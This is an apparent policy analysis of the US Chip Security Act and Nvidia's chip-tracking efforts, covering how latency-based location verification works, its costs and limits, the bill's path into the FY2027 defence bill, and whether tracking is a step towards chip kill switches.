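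*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) reports that the original bill of May 2025 had shorter deadlines than the version the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Rehman, who says she has no legal background, assumes that industry pressure lengthened them. She also objects that the inspections need only be "periodic". A buyer who knows when an inspector is coming can bring chips back for the day, which is why nuclear inspectors arrive unannounced or at short notice. She is right about the risk, but "periodic" doesn't rule out surprise visits, and the department could require them in its rules.

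Another change between March and June received less attention. The committee's version required verification "to the maximum extent practicable", but the June text requires it only to the extent consistent with the department's recommendations. An administration that disliked the Act could therefore weaken it by recommending very little.

### Could Nvidia do it?

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, publicly opposed the proposed Act and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

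Nvidia apparently took a different view in private. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the Act, told MIT Technology Review that the company's representatives had reacted to the technical requirements with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Foster said they never put it in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to the magazine's request for confirmation. His account helps his own bill, so it would be weak evidence on its own, but Nvidia had already released software that could indicate which country a chip was in. The association speaks for many companies, and what Nvidia can do easily may be harder for a smaller one, but "potentially infeasible" poorly described what the largest supplier could do.

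### Into the defence bill

Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so a measure inside it has a much better chance of passing than one that stands alone. In 2025 Nvidia lobbied successfully, with White House support, to keep a different chip-export measure out of that year's bill. Faisal reports that at the hearing on 3 December 2026, Senator Jim Banks accused the company of spending $5 million on that campaign.

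On the same day, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal describes him as the last lawmaker who needed to approve the package.

The text followed within a week, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated 8 December. CFi.CN's *美国防法案拟禁英伟达Blackwell芯片出口18个月* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, says the bill would make companies strictly track where their chips go to prevent smuggling, ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for 18 months, and create a licensing system for remote access to AI chips. The report also says a vote was expected within days. Some form of tracking is therefore likely to become law. For shutdown controls, the tracking requirement matters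 less than whether the clause on kill switches keeps its June wording.

The defence bill also shows why tracking has become more attractive to Congress. It would limit shipments of certain chips to China and Macao to half the amount shipped to US customers, according to RIA Novosti's *В США ужесточат ограничения на экспорт чипов в Китай* (2026). A limit like this counts only the chips that sellers declare, so it means little unless the government can also find out how many are smuggled.

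### How location verification works

The most promising method uses a signal's travel time. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a private key that only it holds and sends back the signed number, and the server measures the round-trip time. The signature shows which chip answered, and the round-trip time shows the farthest that chip can be from the server.

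Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and no signal can travel faster. The signal has to go there and back, so a reply that takes *t* milliseconds must come from within 150 × *t* kilometres. If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip after four milliseconds, the chip must be within 600 kilometres, and is probably within 400, because signals in optical fibre move at about two-thirds of the speed of light. Shenzhen, in southern China, is about 2,600 kilometres away, so a reply from a chip there would take at least 17 milliseconds.

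A timed signal addresses the weakness that relay thieves exploit in keyless cars. An owner can delay a reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it arrive sooner than physics allows, so a quick reply proves that the device holding the chip's key is nearby. A slow reply proves very little, because the network may be congested. And if someone extracted the key, a device in Singapore could reply in the chip's place while the chip was elsewhere.

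In September 2026, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared timed signals with the alternatives. *Tracking AI Chips* judges each method by whether its results can be verified, how accurate and secure it is, and whether it can be repeated. Timed signals did better than other ways of locating chips remotely, inventory software, video inspections and asking owners to mail chips in. The researchers recommend combining timed signals with physical inspections, which would follow up on suspicious results.

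The method can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best, according to CSET work reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). In fibre, 20 miles corresponds to a delay of a third of a millisecond, so even small network delays make the result less precise. The method can distinguish Malaysia from China, but it can't identify a specific warehouse.

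### What it costs and what it can miss

CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". Timed signals become cheaper than inspections as the number of chips grows, because the same servers can check many more chips, but an inspector has to travel to every site.

Inspectors can save work by checking a sample. If a buyer has secretly moved 10% of its chips, an inspector who asks to see 30 chips, picked at random by serial number, has a 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96%, chance of finding at least one missing. If only 1% are gone, the chance drops to 26%, and the inspector would need a sample of about 300 to be 95% sure. Sampling is therefore good at catching a shell company that ships everything to China and disappears, but bad at catching a large data centre that quietly sells a few old machines.

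False alarms could also become a burden. Suppose a million chips abroad have to answer once a week, and one lawful chip in a thousand fails to answer because of maintenance or a network fault. Officials would get 1,000 false alerts a week. The June text allows companies a reasonable time to investigate or repair a mechanism before reporting a failure. That would prevent many false alerts, but it would also give smugglers more time before a missing chip is reported.

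Above all, a smuggler can disconnect the chip. Location verification is fail-open, so the chip will stop responding but keep computing. The government then knows that the chip has stopped responding and who was supposed to have it. It can question that buyer, refuse further sales or prosecute, but it can't take back the computing power. CSET therefore expects the method to produce leads and raise smugglers' costs, and warns that the method's shortcomings have received too little attention.

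Someone also has to keep track of where each chip should be. CSET wants one body to be responsible for this, even when a chip changes hands several times. It also wants an independent organisation certified by the government to run the servers, because otherwise a company might investigate sales from which it had profited. At first, though, CSET would let companies choose their own methods, so that the government could see which ones worked before imposing any.

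### Nvidia's own tracking software

In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres. In November 2026 Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that cloud companies there would have to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official Nvidia partners.

On 30 November Nvidia went further and said it would require "neocloud" providers outside the United States, newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to use Fleet Intelligence. The software lets them verify the identity and location of their chips for American government audits. It uses data from the servers and the delay in their communications, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Customers don't pay for it (Martin, *Nvidia To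 Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026).

The requirement targets a likely route for diversion but leaves large gaps. Nvidia said the software covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips, which is only about 1% of the AI chips it sold in 2025 and expects to sell in 2026. Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia gave no start date. The requirement doesn't cover foreign buyers that aren't neoclouds, and a dishonest buyer can still turn a chip off or move it out of reach of the network. The customer and the seller also run the system themselves, which is the conflict of interest that CSET wants to avoid. Nvidia says it will keep visiting customers' sites to check on its chips, but those inspections wouldn't be independent either.

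Nvidia seems to have been responding to political pressure, because it made the announcement three days before its chief executive appeared before the Senate, while lawmakers were deciding what to put in the defence bill. The company may have wanted to reduce smuggling anyway, but it could have imposed this requirement a year earlier.

### Who pays and who benefits

Activation Lock was a selling point for phone makers because it made their phones less attractive to thieves. A chip buyer gets much less from a shutdown control.

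| | Phone lock | Car immobiliser | Location verification | Shutdown control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main cost | Development by the maker | Up to 50 euros per car | Servers, inspections and paperwork | New hardware, licence renewals and the risk of a wrongful shutdown |
| Main beneficiary | The owner | The owner and insurers | Governments that restrict exports | Governments that restrict exports or AI development |
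| Does the user want it? | Usually | Usually | A little, for keeping track of stock | Rarely |

Nvidia or one of its resellers still gets paid for chips that are later smuggled, much as phone companies could earn from replacing stolen phones. But smuggled chips are probably only a small part of Nvidia's business, and if other customers would have bought them, stopping the smuggling would cost Nvidia almost nothing. Losing the trust of lawful foreign buyers could cost it far more, which would explain why it now accepts tracking but has fought kill switches.

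Chips are in one respect easier to regulate than phones or cars, because a rule that binds Nvidia and a few other American designers would cover most of the world's advanced AI chips. These companies could build the mechanism in before sale, so its spread wouldn't depend on owners making a dealer appointment. But having so few companies also concentrates the opposition. Nvidia can spend millions of dollars fighting a single bill, while the people who would benefit from less smuggling are scattered and mostly unaware of it. Foreign cloud companies would bear much of the inconvenience but have no votes in American elections.

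Phones also show how a voluntary tool can become a legal duty. Apple's lock showed that the technology worked, which made it hard for other companies to call a mandate unrealistic. Fleet Intelligence has had a similar effect on the argument over chips. But a mandate may add little to what companies already do voluntarily, as happened with Minnesota's phone law. The same could happen with the Chip Security Act, since the June text lets the department choose among several mechanisms. If the department decided that Fleet Intelligence was good enough, the law would mostly extend Nvidia's existing practice to more customers. A stronger law would need a test that the voluntary tool might fail, like California's reset requirement. For chips, the test could require signed replies to a server that neither Nvidia nor the buyer controls.

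### A step towards a kill switch, or a substitute?

Location verification is a technical step towards a shutdown control. Both need a private key in each chip, a record of who should have that chip, and a body that chips or their owners contact regularly. Once all that exists, a licensing authority would know which chips to cut off.

Preventing the chip from working is still a big step. A chip with Fleet Intelligence works without it, and a shutdown control would need at least new firmware, plus new circuits if it had to withstand a determined owner. The June text avoids this by not directing any location mechanism that needs physical changes to the hardware.

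Politically, location verification looks more like a substitute for kill switches. Members of Congress can vote for it without frightening foreign customers, and Nvidia can use it to show that it takes smuggling seriously. If tracking reduces diversion, demand for a more drastic measure will fall. If the department accepts weak tracking and smuggling continues, companies can still ask for time to improve the tracking before anyone turns to kill switches.

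That could change if large numbers of chips stopped reporting in and investigators couldn't find them. London's police could see stolen phones reconnect abroad, but they still pressed Apple until it helped make the phones harder to reactivate. American officials who could count the missing chips but not disable them might make a similar demand. They would have a harder time getting it, because some of the suspects would be Nvidia's own customers, whereas Apple's customers were the victims of the theft.

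Tracking can replace a shutdown control only against smuggling. It can't force a lawful owner to obey a limit on training, and it can't stop a dangerous system, even if the authorities know exactly where the chips are. The Act also exempts chips in the United States, where leading developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic are based. People who want shutdown controls to enforce training limits or stop dangerous systems would need separate legislation, and they couldn't count on support from lawmakers whose main concern is China.
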